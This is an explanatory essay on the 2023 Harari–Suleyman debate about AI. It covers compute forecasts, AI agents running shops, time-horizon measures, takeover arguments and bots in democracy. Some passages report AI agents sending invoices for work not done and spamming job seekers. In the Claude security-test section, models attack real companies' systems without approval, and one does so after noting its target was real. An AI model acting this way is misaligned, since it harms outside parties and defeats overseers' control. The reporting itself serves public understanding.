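# Harari versus Suleyman: The Economist's 2023 debate on AI's future

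## The conversation, its speakers and the forecast for 2028

On 11 September 2023 The Economist filmed a conversation about artificial intelligence between the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari and the British entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. The magazine's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, moderated. Suleyman forecast that within five years AI systems would carry out long practical tasks as well as produce text and images. He argued that people could contain such systems, meaning keep them under control through technical, legal and political limits. Harari said he could not judge from outside the industry how likely the forecast was, but he thought that if it was right, it described the end of human-dominated history.

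The film dates from the first year of public excitement about chatbots. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger language model, GPT-4, in March 2023. (A language model is a program that learns to produce text from a vast body of existing text.) Later that March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and Harari signed it.

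### The film and the people in it

The Economist released a short version of the debate on 14 September. The full 46 minutes went up on Harari's YouTube channel three days later as The Economist's *Mustafa Suleyman & Yuval Noah Harari* (2023), with "FULL DEBATE" in the title. The Economist's *Yuval Noah Harari and Mustafa Suleyman on the future of AI* (2023), the magazine's own page, followed on 27 September in the Newsmakers series.

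Minton Beddoes opened with the year 2028 and asked about the benefits before the dangers. She then took the risks in what she called "order of badness", starting with jobs, then liberal democracy, then the weakening of the nation state. Just past halfway, she turned to remedies, which led the three to discuss freely downloadable models, the rivalry between the United States and China, and whether AI could have agency. Harari described a financial crash that no human could understand. At the end she asked Suleyman why he kept building the technology, and Harari whether humanity would regret it.

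Harari taught at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and had become famous through *Sapiens*, a history of humankind. Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and now ran Inflection AI, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi and hoped to build the product he was forecasting. He was also promoting *The Coming Wave*, his new book on the spread of AI and synthetic biology, which he discussed on The Economist's science podcast in *Mustafa Suleyman on the coming age of AI*.

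Minton Beddoes, the moderator, introduced Suleyman on camera as "a fellow director on The Economist board" and mentioned their board meetings. Both therefore helped to govern the company that made the film. She still asked him hard questions, pressing him on what would stop an angry teenager with a downloaded model from shutting down a hospital, and on whether a country can sensibly give up a capability that its rival keeps.

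### A thousandfold in five years

Suleyman's forecast is easier to check than most because it included a number. He said in The Economist's film that over the next five years the leading companies would train models "over 1,000 times larger" than GPT-4. He seems to have meant the computing power used in training rather than the number of adjustable values inside a model, since his next sentence said that each tenfold increase in training computation tends to bring new abilities. He expected a thousandfold increase, which is three such steps, to produce models that could plan over time, generating a sequence of actions where GPT-4 produced a single piece of text.

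At a constant growth rate, the forecast of a thousandfold rise in training compute over five years amounts to roughly a fourfold increase every year (if *g* is the yearly growth factor, *g*⁵ = 1,000, so *g* ≈ 3.98).

Suleyman's 2023 forecast needed only the existing trend in computing power to continue, and allowed for some slowing. The newsletter The AI Corner puts the growth of frontier computing power at four to five times a year, which compounds to between 1,024 and 3,125 times over five years. Suleyman (2026), in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, counted about 10¹⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in the early deep-learning models of 2010 and over 10²⁶ in the largest models of 2025. That is a trillionfold increase in fifteen years, or a little more than sixfold a year, which is faster than the newsletter's estimate.

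It is less clear whether any single model will use a thousand times GPT-4's training compute by 2028. OpenAI never published GPT-4's figure, but a common outside estimate is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the target would be about 2 × 10²⁸. "Over 10²⁶" in 2025 is at least five times GPT-4, whereas two years of fourfold annual growth would have given sixteen times. But his figure is a minimum and the true one may be much higher, so the comparison is only weak evidence that growth has fallen behind that pace.

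In the same 2026 essay, Suleyman predicted "another 1000x increase in effective compute" by the end of 2028. Effective compute includes the savings from better algorithms, and he cited research in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Growth in hardware and spending multiplies that by four or five, for a total of 11 to 14 times a year. Over the 32 months or so that he allowed, this compounds to between 650-fold and 1,170-fold, so a thousandfold increase requires growth near the top of the range. The prediction is roughly in line with the trends, but it uses a different measure from his 2023 prediction, which was about compute actually used and should be scored on that basis.

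### The modern Turing test

Minton Beddoes asked what this would mean in practice, and Suleyman answered by proposing a test. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if it could pass for a human in written conversation. Suleyman thought that language models had more or less done this already, and that their success had revealed little about what they could do. He suggested giving an AI $100,000 and having it build a product business. The AI would research the market, design a product, produce images and blueprints, find a manufacturer, negotiate the price, arrange shipping straight to customers and collect the revenue.

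He called a system that can do this artificial capable intelligence, or ACI. He placed it between the chatbots of 2023 and artificial general intelligence, the hypothetical machine that matches people at everything. ACI's distinguishing feature is autonomy, which means it carries out a series of actions without a human approving each step.

Two months earlier, Suleyman (2023) had set out a harder version of the test in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, with a sum to be earned and a much earlier date.

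| | Essay, July 2023 | Film, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Goal | $1 million in sales on a retail web platform | A product made and sold; no sum named |
| Time allowed | "A few months" | Three months |
| Left to humans | Approving some points, opening a bank account, signing | Some "tricky steps" |
| Forecast | Possibly "as little as two years away" | Most of the task, "quite likely", within five years |

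The film's version is much easier to satisfy. An AI that did most of the steps but lost all the money would fit what Suleyman told Minton Beddoes, but it would plainly fail the test in the essay. At Davos in January 2024, he again said that AI would be able to create and run a business within five years, according to a news story reposted in the Link mailing list's *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*.

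Journalists had mocked the idea as soon as it became public in June 2023. Gizmodo called it something only the "wealth-obsessed realm of big tech" could produce. Hackaday (2023) objected, more convincingly, that most people would fail the test and that a spreadsheet that picks mutual funds would eventually pass it. The spreadsheet would miss the deadline, since money growing at seven per cent a year takes 34 years to increase tenfold. Most people would indeed fail, but Suleyman had written that he did not want to know whether the machine was intelligent "as such", only what it could do. Still, profit depends on luck, competitors and the state of the market, so a single pass or failure would reveal rather little about the AI.

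### AI shopkeepers, simulated and real

By late 2026 several groups had let AI agents run businesses, and the results depend heavily on whether the customers exist.

The best models do well in simulations. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run an imaginary vending-machine business for a year, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra finished the simulated year with an average of $15,515. Princeton University's CEO-Bench is harder. A model gets $1 million and 500 simulated days to run a start-up, with 34 tools and 26 groups of customers whose tastes it has to infer from their behaviour. According to *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 金融界, most models ended with less money than they started with, but the best run of Claude Fable 5 finished with $47.1 million, a 47-fold return. The essay's test requires a tenfold return, but over a much shorter period.

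AI models have done worse at running real shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 trial with the evaluation company Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic wrote in *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) that the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

Andon Labs then moved on to businesses open to the public. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, had a budget of $21,000 for a café with human baristas. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) cites Associated Press figures of $5,700 in sales and over $16,000 in spending in the first month. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers.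 It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs said the waste happened because the model has no record of an old order once it drops out of the text the model can take in at one time.

According to Komando.com's *World's first AI store manager* (2026), Luna, the AI agent at the San Francisco shop Andon Market, received $100,000, the same sum as in Suleyman's test, and signed a lease, haggled with suppliers and hired people. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna later dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. A visitor from the news site SFGate found no customers and a business losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

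Two shorter trials used newer models and left people out. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned no revenue, and most of them were idle most of the time. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it had not done, and Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and spammed them.

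Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* followed on 5 December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each devised and started five businesses, with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) lists the rules: no human help, no unsolicited messages, easy refunds, delivery within a day, and nothing that a customer could get just by asking a chatbot. All fifteen businesses lost money. The average loss was $89 for OpenAI's model, $203 for Anthropic's and $256 for Google's. Anthropic's model made eleven of the twelve sales, but OpenAI's came first without selling anything because it spent so little.

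None of these trials replicates Suleyman's test. Seventy-seven hours is a tiny part of three months, and the delivery rule makes it almost impossible to have a product manufactured. But the results differ for his two versions of the test. Agents now find suppliers, negotiate, hire, build websites and take payments, which covers much of the list he read out in the film, two years ahead of his date. They have not made money from real customers, though, and are nowhere near the essay's million.

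### How long a task can an AI finish?

A business is a noisy measure of AI capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a cleaner one called the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then find the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. It was around an hour in March 2025, and the best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026.

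Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours. Reaching that from 27 hours takes a little over four doublings, or fifteen months at METR's rate. That would bring a three-month task within reach early in 2028, so Suleyman's date looks about right by this estimate.

This estimate is generous, though, because it allows one failure in every two attempts and assumes that running a business resembles the tasks METR can score. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents perform substantially worse when scored holistically rather than by an algorithm. For its November update, METR also tested work that calls for judgement. Models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are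 Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a similar result at the research group Epoch AI, where six models attempted the group's own work and none met the standard it sets for employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to quantify the gap by comparing horizons projected from METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google had published about AI on their own research tasks. At 80 per cent reliability, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and he found that the gap was growing. A factor of 33 equals about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's pace. If a gap of that size also applies to shopkeeping, which nobody has measured, the forecast for the three-month task would move from early 2028 to the second half of 2029.

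### Reception

The film drew very little criticism, and a copy of its YouTube page from May 2024 shows 857,229 views. About half of the 21 comments on the page side with Harari and none with Suleyman. One viewer compared Suleyman to the tobacco lobbyist in *Thank You for Smoking*, and another wrote, "One guy cares about people. One guy wants to get rich." Another suggested saving the video and watching it again in five years. These comments are not a fair sample of viewers, since there are so few of them and the channel is Harari's.

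The film itself drew little professional comment. getAbstract, which sells summaries of books and talks, gave *What Does the AI Revolution Mean for Our Future?* a rating of 10 and called it a "balanced look". *Sky's the limit or end of days*, a two-sentence notice on the technology blog The Digital Speaker, compared the exchange to "cosmic ping-pong". The press wrote more about the modern Turing test, mostly before filming.

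## Tool or agent: whether AI takes control from humans

Harari took Suleyman's forecast for 2028 as given and asked who would hold power in a world with machines that act. His argument, as he put it in The Economist's film, has five steps, and he left the fourth unspoken:

1. No earlier technology could make a decision. President Truman chose to bomb Hiroshima; the atom bomb did not.
2. No earlier technology could create an idea. A radio or a printing press copied and spread what some person had composed.
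3. AI can do both, and within five years it will be able to act on its ideas in important areas.
4. Whoever makes the decisions and creates the ideas holds power.
5. Power therefore passes from humans to AI.

Harari called this the end of "human-dominated history", but said he did not necessarily mean the destruction of humankind. History would continue "with somebody else in control". He did not think this outcome was certain, and said people were still in control and would remain so for perhaps five, ten or thirty years. He agreed that AI could bring much better health care and higher living standards, but worried that the deal would not be worth it.

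The first two steps are roughly true. A landmine goes off without anyone's approval at that moment, but it follows a rule that a person set in advance, so we can still identify who decided. The printing press fits the argument less well. In *Nexus*, his 2024 history of information networks, Harari himself argues that printing spread the fear of witches, according to a round-up of reviews in The Week. The press could only copy, yet it changed what large numbers of people believed without anyone deciding that it should. So people can lose control of a technology's effects even when the technology makes no decisions.

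The fourth step is much weaker. In an El País interview, Jiménez Barca's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), Harari gave AlphaGo as an example of AI that invents. This program from Suleyman's old laboratory, DeepMind, beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2016, and Harari said it won by inventing a new way to play. That seems fair. But although AlphaGo also chose every one of its moves, it gained no power over anybody, because people let it decide only where to put the stones. A bank's loan-scoring program invents nothing, yet it has real power over applicants because the bank acts on its output. Power seems to depend on which decisions people hand over, so Harari needs a reason to expect that they will hand over the important ones. He offered little support for that in 2023 and rather more later.

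### Language as an operating system

The part of the argument about ideas came from Harari's April 2023 essay in The Economist, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*. He wrote that people had always feared machines that would kill, enslave or replace them by physical means, but he thought the danger now lay in AI's command of language. He compared language to an operating system, the software on which a computer's other programs run.

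Harari explained the comparison more fully to Nathan Gardels, the editor of Noema magazine, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* (2024). Humans dominate the planet because they can cooperate in very large numbers. Strangers cooperate only if they agree on laws, norms and plans, and they reach that agreement largely through shared stories. A machine that produces convincing language could therefore change the stories a society depends on without using force.

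On 12 September 2023, the day after the filming, Harari took the idea further at the CogX festival in London. Taylor (2023), in *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat*, quotes his prediction that within a few years AI would probably "eat up all of human culture" since the Stone Age and start producing a new one. He argued that organic biology limits human creativity but not AI's. He also answered the objection that people had raised similar alarms about steam engines and aeroplanes and that things had worked out in the end. He said that "in the end" was not good enough, because industrial societies had needed a century or more of failed experiments to get it right, including European imperialism, communism and Nazism.

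Harari had broadened the claim by January 2026, when he spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that AI will take over "anything made of words", including law, books and religion. He gave the example of Judaism, which gives authority to people who have learned its texts, and said that no human can remember all of those texts but an AI easily can.

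This argument has the same gap as the one about decisions. An AI that knows the texts best gains authority over believers only if they accept its readings as binding, and experts have often lacked authority. Harari himself gave examples when he told Gardels that nuclear physicists in Iran, Israel and the Soviet Union took their orders from experts in theology or ideology.

*The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a review of *Nexus* in the libertarian magazine Reason, doubts that people are so easy to sway. Harari points to the spread of the QAnon conspiracy theory, but the review replies that it convinced only a subset of Americans who were already disposed to believe such things, so it does not follow that nearly everyone will succumb to ideologies written by AI. This is a good answer to the claim about persuasion, but it is weaker against another of Harari's Davos predictions,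 that most of the words in people's minds will soon originate in a machine. A large enough volume of text could change a culture a good deal even if no single piece of it converted anyone.

### The fleet from planet Zircon

The sharpest exchange in The Economist's film began when Harari compared AI to an alien invasion. He imagined someone announcing that a fleet of spaceships was on its way from "planet Zircon or whatever", carrying highly intelligent beings who would arrive in five years and take over Earth. They might be nice, and they might cure cancer and solve climate change, but nobody could be sure. He said humanity was now in that position, except that these aliens were coming from the laboratory.

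Suleyman called this "an unhelpful characterization of the nature of the technology". He objected that an alien has agency by default, whereas AI systems would be "tools that we can apply in narrow settings".

Harari was willing to say that AI systems only potentially have agency, but he kept his conclusion. He said people could try to prevent them from developing it, but the systems would be highly intelligent and might develop it anyway, a combination he found "very, very frightening". He added that atom bombs and printing presses had never had that potential. He thought stopping something more intelligent than humans from developing agency would be very difficult, though he did not call it impossible.

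Harari's position was easier to defend once he retreated to potential agency, but most of his comparison with an alien invasion no longer applied. The fleet is frightening because it is certainly coming and its crew already have plans, whereas an AI with only potential agency poses a risk of unknown size. That risk may well be enough to justify caution, which Suleyman himself recommended a few minutes later, but it is much less than the threat of an invasion. When Harari explained the word "alien" to Gardels the following year, he left out the spaceships. He said AI was alien because it processes information and makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from humans.

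### Goals, autonomy and delegation

Harari and Suleyman conflated three questions: whether an AI has goals of its own, whether it acts without a human approving each step, and whether people let it make decisions they used to make themselves.

The answers can differ for the same system. The AI shopkeepers that Andon Labs put in charge of real businesses acted without approval for weeks, but Andon Labs had given them their goal. The loan-scoring program has no goals and takes no actions, yet the bank delegates to it. Suleyman's objection to the aliens was about goals. Harari told Jiménez Barca that an agent is "an entity that makes decisions", a definition that doesn't specify whose goals the decisions serve. The shopkeepers are agents by that definition but tools in Suleyman's usage, so much of the disagreement was about the meaning of "agent".

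A year after the film, Harari gave his best argument that people could lose control of AI that acts by itself inside their institutions. He told Gardels that Hollywood's robot rebellion was "nowhere in sight" and that the AIs of 2024 were idiots outside their narrow fields. He compared them to a corporate tax lawyer, who is weaker than any lion in the savannah but more powerful than all the world's lions inside the American legal system, because she knows how to use it. AI systems don't need to build armies or factories if banks, hospitals and armed forces install them, and Harari expected "AI bureaucrats" to give the orders.

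Gardels asked whether the companies could switch AI off. Harari thought this would work for a small malfunction in one place. But he said that once AI had been in every hospital and school system for a few years, switching it off would be as unrealistic as pulling the plug on the Industrial Revolution.

This shows that people could become dependent on AI, not that AI would rule them. Nobody can switch off the electricity grid either, and the grid does not rule anyone. People are dependent on a system rather than ruled by it if they can still change what it does while it runs. Harari's main example does not fit his claim well. Social media companies set their algorithms to increase the time users spend on the platforms, and the algorithms did so by spreading outrage, which nobody had asked for. But the companies could have changed that target whenever they liked, and they earned advertising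 money by keeping it. The episode is good evidence that an AI with an assigned goal can do harm its makers did not foresee, but it does little to show that they had lost control.

Harari also needed to explain why people would delegate so much to AI, and he did so at Davos. Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who moderated, pointed out that people still enjoy the Olympics although machines are faster than any runner, and said she would value a book by Harari above one by an AI. According to Digital Watch's transcript, Harari replied by comparing a human financial adviser, whose life story clients can sympathise with, to an AI adviser that has no life story but gives better advice. He asked which one clients would follow. His implied answer, the AI, seems right where people want results, as they do from advisers, doctors and generals, and anyone who refuses to delegate risks losing to a rival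 who does.

### Can a company leave agency out?

Suleyman's reference to "tools" for "narrow settings" is hard to reconcile with what he forecast minutes earlier in The Economist's film. He had predicted an AI that could do most of the work of a product business, and said it could be applied to "many, many different parts of our economy". Such an AI would not be confined to narrow settings, and it would be a tool only in the sense that it served somebody else's purposes.

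Suleyman's best reply is that developers choose what to build. He said the systems were "not autonomous tools by default", since companies have to engineer the abilities they want and the constraints around them. He had some trouble sticking to this position. His forecast relied on new capabilities that "emerge" as computing power grows, but soon afterwards he said that capabilities "don't just naturally emerge from the models". He may have meant that skills emerge from training while autonomy comes from what engineers add afterwards, such as memory, access to other software and permission to act, which would be a sensible distinction. But when Minton Beddoes pressed him on how often AI had surprised its makers, he conceded that it was "a very fair question" and turned to which abilities to rule out.

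He did not stick to the word "tool" either. In his 2024 TED talk, *What is AI anyway?*, Suleyman, by then chief executive of Microsoft AI, proposed thinking of AI as "a new digital species". McKay, in *AI as a "New Digital Species"*, took this to mean that AI was no longer a mere tool, and judged the metaphor "likely premature". "Species" also seems no more helpful than "alien", since both words suggest a living thing with interests of its own.

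Suleyman returned to the engineering argument in August 2025. In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (Suleyman, 2025), he warned of systems that would imitate consciousness so well that people would campaign for their rights. He thought developers could build one within two or three years, without expensive new training, by combining ingredients such as memory, a claim to subjective experience, apparent motivation, goal-setting and autonomy. His main point was that such a system would appear only if somebody chose to build it. He called the fear that deception or runaway self-improvement might emerge without design an "unhelpful and simplistic anthropomorphism".

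In the same essay, Suleyman explains why companies are unlikely to leave these ingredients out. An agent is less useful the more of its sub-goals people have to specify in advance, so he expected that letting AI define more complex goals for itself was "likely a necessary step" towards its full value. He wrote that the capabilities on his list "seem inevitable". Any one developer can withhold them, but he did not expect the industry to do so. He mostly asked instead for a rule about how AI presents itself. In a passage that the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) highlighted, he wants AI that never claims to suffer or to wish to live autonomously. A system could follow that rule and still take actions that nobody had approved.

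### What Claude did in 2026

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which versions of Claude broke into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe.

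The incidents are clear evidence about autonomy. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody had approved the real targets. One model wrote in its reasoning that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. Another stopped as soon as it concluded the systems were real. That may have been luck, since it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

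In July the company treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it mistook them for simulated ones. By September it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also thought it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

The incidents reveal much less about the models' goals. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models pursued a goal beyond the assigned exercise, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight. This is evidence against the alien fleet comparison, at least for these models. It is not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning only partly reveals its internal processes and because Anthropic was assessing its own product. METR has since agreed to investigate independently. The models in the tests also had instructions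 to carry out attacks and lacked the safeguards of the released versions, so the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

This considerably weakens Suleyman's engineering argument. Nobody at Anthropic set out to build a reckless model, the tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, and the company could not find a single root cause. But there is also some support for his view that developers can shape these systems. In a simulated version of the worst incident, the model responsible was willing to take severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic's developers could evidently reduce a trait they had never intended, though they were still some way from removing it.

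### Who owns the aliens?

Several critics think the word "alien" distracts from the companies that build and sell AI. The software vendor Electe argues in its newsletter, in *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, that the danger comes from an industry that rewards speed and user engagement over prudence. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology "prophets" of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. The historian Jill Lepore told Scientific American that an "Artificial State" is being built, in which people no longer consent to their government and corporate-owned machines rule them.

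Harari has acknowledged the role of AI's owners. At CogX he said the aliens were coming from California, and at Davos he compared AIs to immigrants who would probably be loyal to a corporation or government in China or the United States. But this is in tension with his conclusion, because humanity as a whole loses control only if the owners lose it too. If AI stays loyal to a Californian company, the people who run that company gain power at everyone else's expense, which is bad but still human-dominated history.

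Harari offered two ways AIs might take control. He illustrated the first at Davos with the legend of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies and lost his country to them. AIs could do the same only if they had aims of their own. Harari asserted in the same speech that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, but gave no evidence for it there. The second way requires no rebellion. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he argued that if a country recognised AIs as legal persons, as many countries recognise corporations, they could run bank accounts, lawsuits and whole companies without human executives or shareholders. This mechanism is more concrete than the alien fleet, and human legislators would have to choose to grant AIs that status.

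Historians have been hard on Harari's methods. In an Atlantic review of *Nexus*, quoted by The Week, Daniel Immerwahr sees in him a "taste for provocative simplifications". *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision* (Immerwahr, 2024) asks in its subtitle whether his warning helps anyone avoid the dangers. Ferguson (2025), in *The Doom Nexus*, calls the scholarship shallow and argues that Harari's books sell because of their prophecies of doom, first about the climate and then about information technology. These criticisms are reasons to distrust the analogies Harari relies on heavily, but they do not show that he is wrong about what AI can do.

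Reason's reviewer criticised Harari's forecast for assuming that bad trends continue indefinitely and that nobody takes countermeasures. That is a fair criticism of much of *Nexus*. The reviewer also argues against the story of an AI that destroys humanity in pursuit of a single aim, on the grounds that no one releases such a product untested. Anthropic's experience makes that argument less reassuring, because the company tested its models and still missed the problem. Suleyman liked the book, and the publisher quotes him calling it "masterful and provocative".

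Three years after the film, Harari still thought humans had time to keep control of AI. "Right now, we are still in control," he told a London audience on 5 October 2026, according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026). He did not want AI development to stop, but recommended using existing systems in medicine and transport while giving up the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people. He also made a new argument, that there was no known case of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one, and gave the example that chickens do not control humans.

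Harari's generalisation that the more intelligent control the less intelligent is reasonable between species, but it fails among humans. As his own example of the physicists shows, people often obey others who are less clever but hold higher office. Harari would answer that the gap between AI and humans is likely to be at least as wide as the one between humans and chickens. If he is right, the example of the physicists offers little reassurance, but his claim is a prediction about future machines that history cannot confirm.

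Harari and Suleyman now nearly agree about AI consciousness. Harari said at Davos that there was "zero evidence" that AIs can feel anything, and Suleyman had used the same phrase about AI consciousness five months earlier. Suleyman fears that people will grant AI rights because it seems to suffer, but Harari thinks they may do it simply because it can manage a company.

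## What AI could do to democracy, finance and work

Harari's claim that power will pass to AI is mostly about machines that do not exist yet. In the film he also described harm that much weaker systems could do to public debate, the financial system and jobs. These warnings are easier to test against history and recent data.

### Democracy as a conversation

Minton Beddoes asked whether liberal democracy would survive if AI transformed the economy it grew up with. Harari's answer in The Economist's film was mainly about communication:

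1. Democracy is a conversation, so a large democracy needs a way for millions of people to talk to one another.
2. Before the 19th century they had none, and democracy existed only on a small scale, in hunter-gatherer tribes and cities such as Athens. Newspapers, the telegraph, radio and television made it possible across a whole country.
3. The conversation has moved online, where bots can pass as human beings.
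4. If people cannot tell whether they are talking to a human, trust collapses, and so does the conversation.
5. Governments must therefore ban fake people, as they ban fake money.

The history is roughly right. The United States is the hardest case to fit, since it had almost four million inhabitants in 1790 and elected its Congress half a century before the telegraph. But most adults there could not vote, and the country already had newspapers, which the post carried cheaply.

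The link between bots and the collapse of trust is weaker. Harari's evidence was that people in the United States could no longer agree on who had won the last election, and he admitted that he was not sure why. That quarrel began in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Many Americans believed the election was stolen because well-known politicians said it was, so a national conversation can evidently break down even when everyone knows that the speakers are human.

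### Can a ban on fake people work like a ban on fake money?

Four months before the film, the philosopher Daniel Dennett compared bots to counterfeit money in an essay for The Atlantic. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his view that counterfeit people are "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and his demand for a law against creating them. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, thought Dennett had amplified worries that Harari raised in The Economist that April, so the two men may have influenced each other.

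The comparison holds in one important respect, since online debate, like trade, depends on trust. A single forged banknote does almost no damage, but states still punish forgery because trade depends on strangers accepting notes without checking each one.

The comparison between fake people and counterfeit money fails on detection. A banknote has one lawful issuer, which prints it with features that are hard to copy, and a bank can compare a suspect note with a real one. People have no issuer, so there is no equivalent check for an online account, which consists of text and pictures that AI can produce. In an experiment that became public in April 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts for months on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments, some of them in the character of a trauma counsellor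 or a rape victim. The forum's moderators found out only when the researchers told them.

A state could create the issuer that the analogy with money lacks. In August 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. These would make the analogy much closer, but the issuer could refuse to give someone a credential, and people could rent theirs out to bots.

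A ban may still be worth having even if detection is unreliable. Police also catch forgers through informers and payment records, and the same methods could expose a political party or marketing firm that runs ten thousand invented voters. These methods would be much less useful against a foreign intelligence service.

Suleyman agreed in the film that impersonation should be banned, but his example involved copying a real person, which is a different problem from inventing a voter. He did not want anyone to create "a digital Zanny" and have her talk nonsense on Twitter. Minton Beddoes could complain about such a copy and prove that it was false, but no real person could do this for an invented voter. Suleyman later added "counterfeit digital people" to the things society should not allow, and said that nobody should use AI for electioneering yet. He said technical mechanisms existed to stop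 impersonation, but did not name one.

Suleyman was also less worried than Harari about trust. He said that hundreds of millions of people had gained the means to broadcast their opinions over the previous 30 years. Many had feared that this would destroy confidence in the news, but he thought societies had "adapted incredibly well", despite some turmoil. Harari replied that giving more people a voice was good, but that bots have no right to free speech. This is a good answer, because banning bots that pose as people silences no one. Suleyman offered no evidence that societies had adapted, and the dispute over the 2020 election suggests that the United States, at least, had not.

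### What AI has done to elections

Minton Beddoes said that her magazine had just examined AI's likely effect on elections and expected it to be relatively small in the short term, because there was so little trust left to lose.

That forecast held up well in 2024, when about half the world's adults lived in countries with national elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 cases of AI-made election content that the magazine Wired had collected. In half of them, nobody meant to deceive. Typically, a campaign had used AI to translate or polish its own material. Most of the deceptive cases would have been cheap to produce without AI, for example by editing a real video or giving it a false caption.

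This fits an objection that a reader, MarkW, made on Econlib in May 2023, under the economist Pierre Lemieux's reply to Harari's April essay. MarkW pointed out that millions of people already write political content for free, so the shortage is of attention rather than text. He also asked how a bot would get anyone to listen to it. Another reader, Dylan, answered that it could start with a text message to a "wrong number". Swindlers already spend weeks of labour befriending people who reply, and a chatbot could do this for almost nothing while remembering everything the victim had said.

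Dylan's argument looks stronger now than it did then. In December 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which voters discussed an election with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. In the United States, a bot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, which is more than political advertising usually achieves. In Canada and Poland the effect on opposition voters was around ten points. The participants had agreed to have the conversation, so these effects are probably larger than a campaign could achieve.

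The participants in those experiments knew that they were talking to an AI. A ban on fake people would therefore not prevent this kind of persuasion, and Harari's argument depends too much on AI posing as human. He had warned in his April essay that AI could use intimacy to change people's opinions. According to cnyes' *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI* (2026), he developed the point in an August 2026 interview, saying that Hitler and Stalin could make a whole nation listen to the radio but could never befriend each listener.

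Lemieux accepted that there was a problem. He described one race to build something like intelligence and another to educate people well enough that neither robots nor tyrants can swindle them, and he feared that the first was ahead. But he thought Harari's remedy would do more harm than the problem it was meant to solve. In April, Harari had called for an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, the American agency that approves new medicines before they can be sold. Lemieux replied that a state in control of AI would use it against disobedient citizens, and that spreading AI among many owners was safer. This is a serious objection to a licensing agency and to a state monopoly on proving who is human, but it has little force against a rule requiring bots to be identified as bots.

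### Which laws make bots identify themselves

California has had such a rule since July 2019, four years before the film. It bans using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. This is close to what Harari wanted, but it did not end the trouble over American elections.

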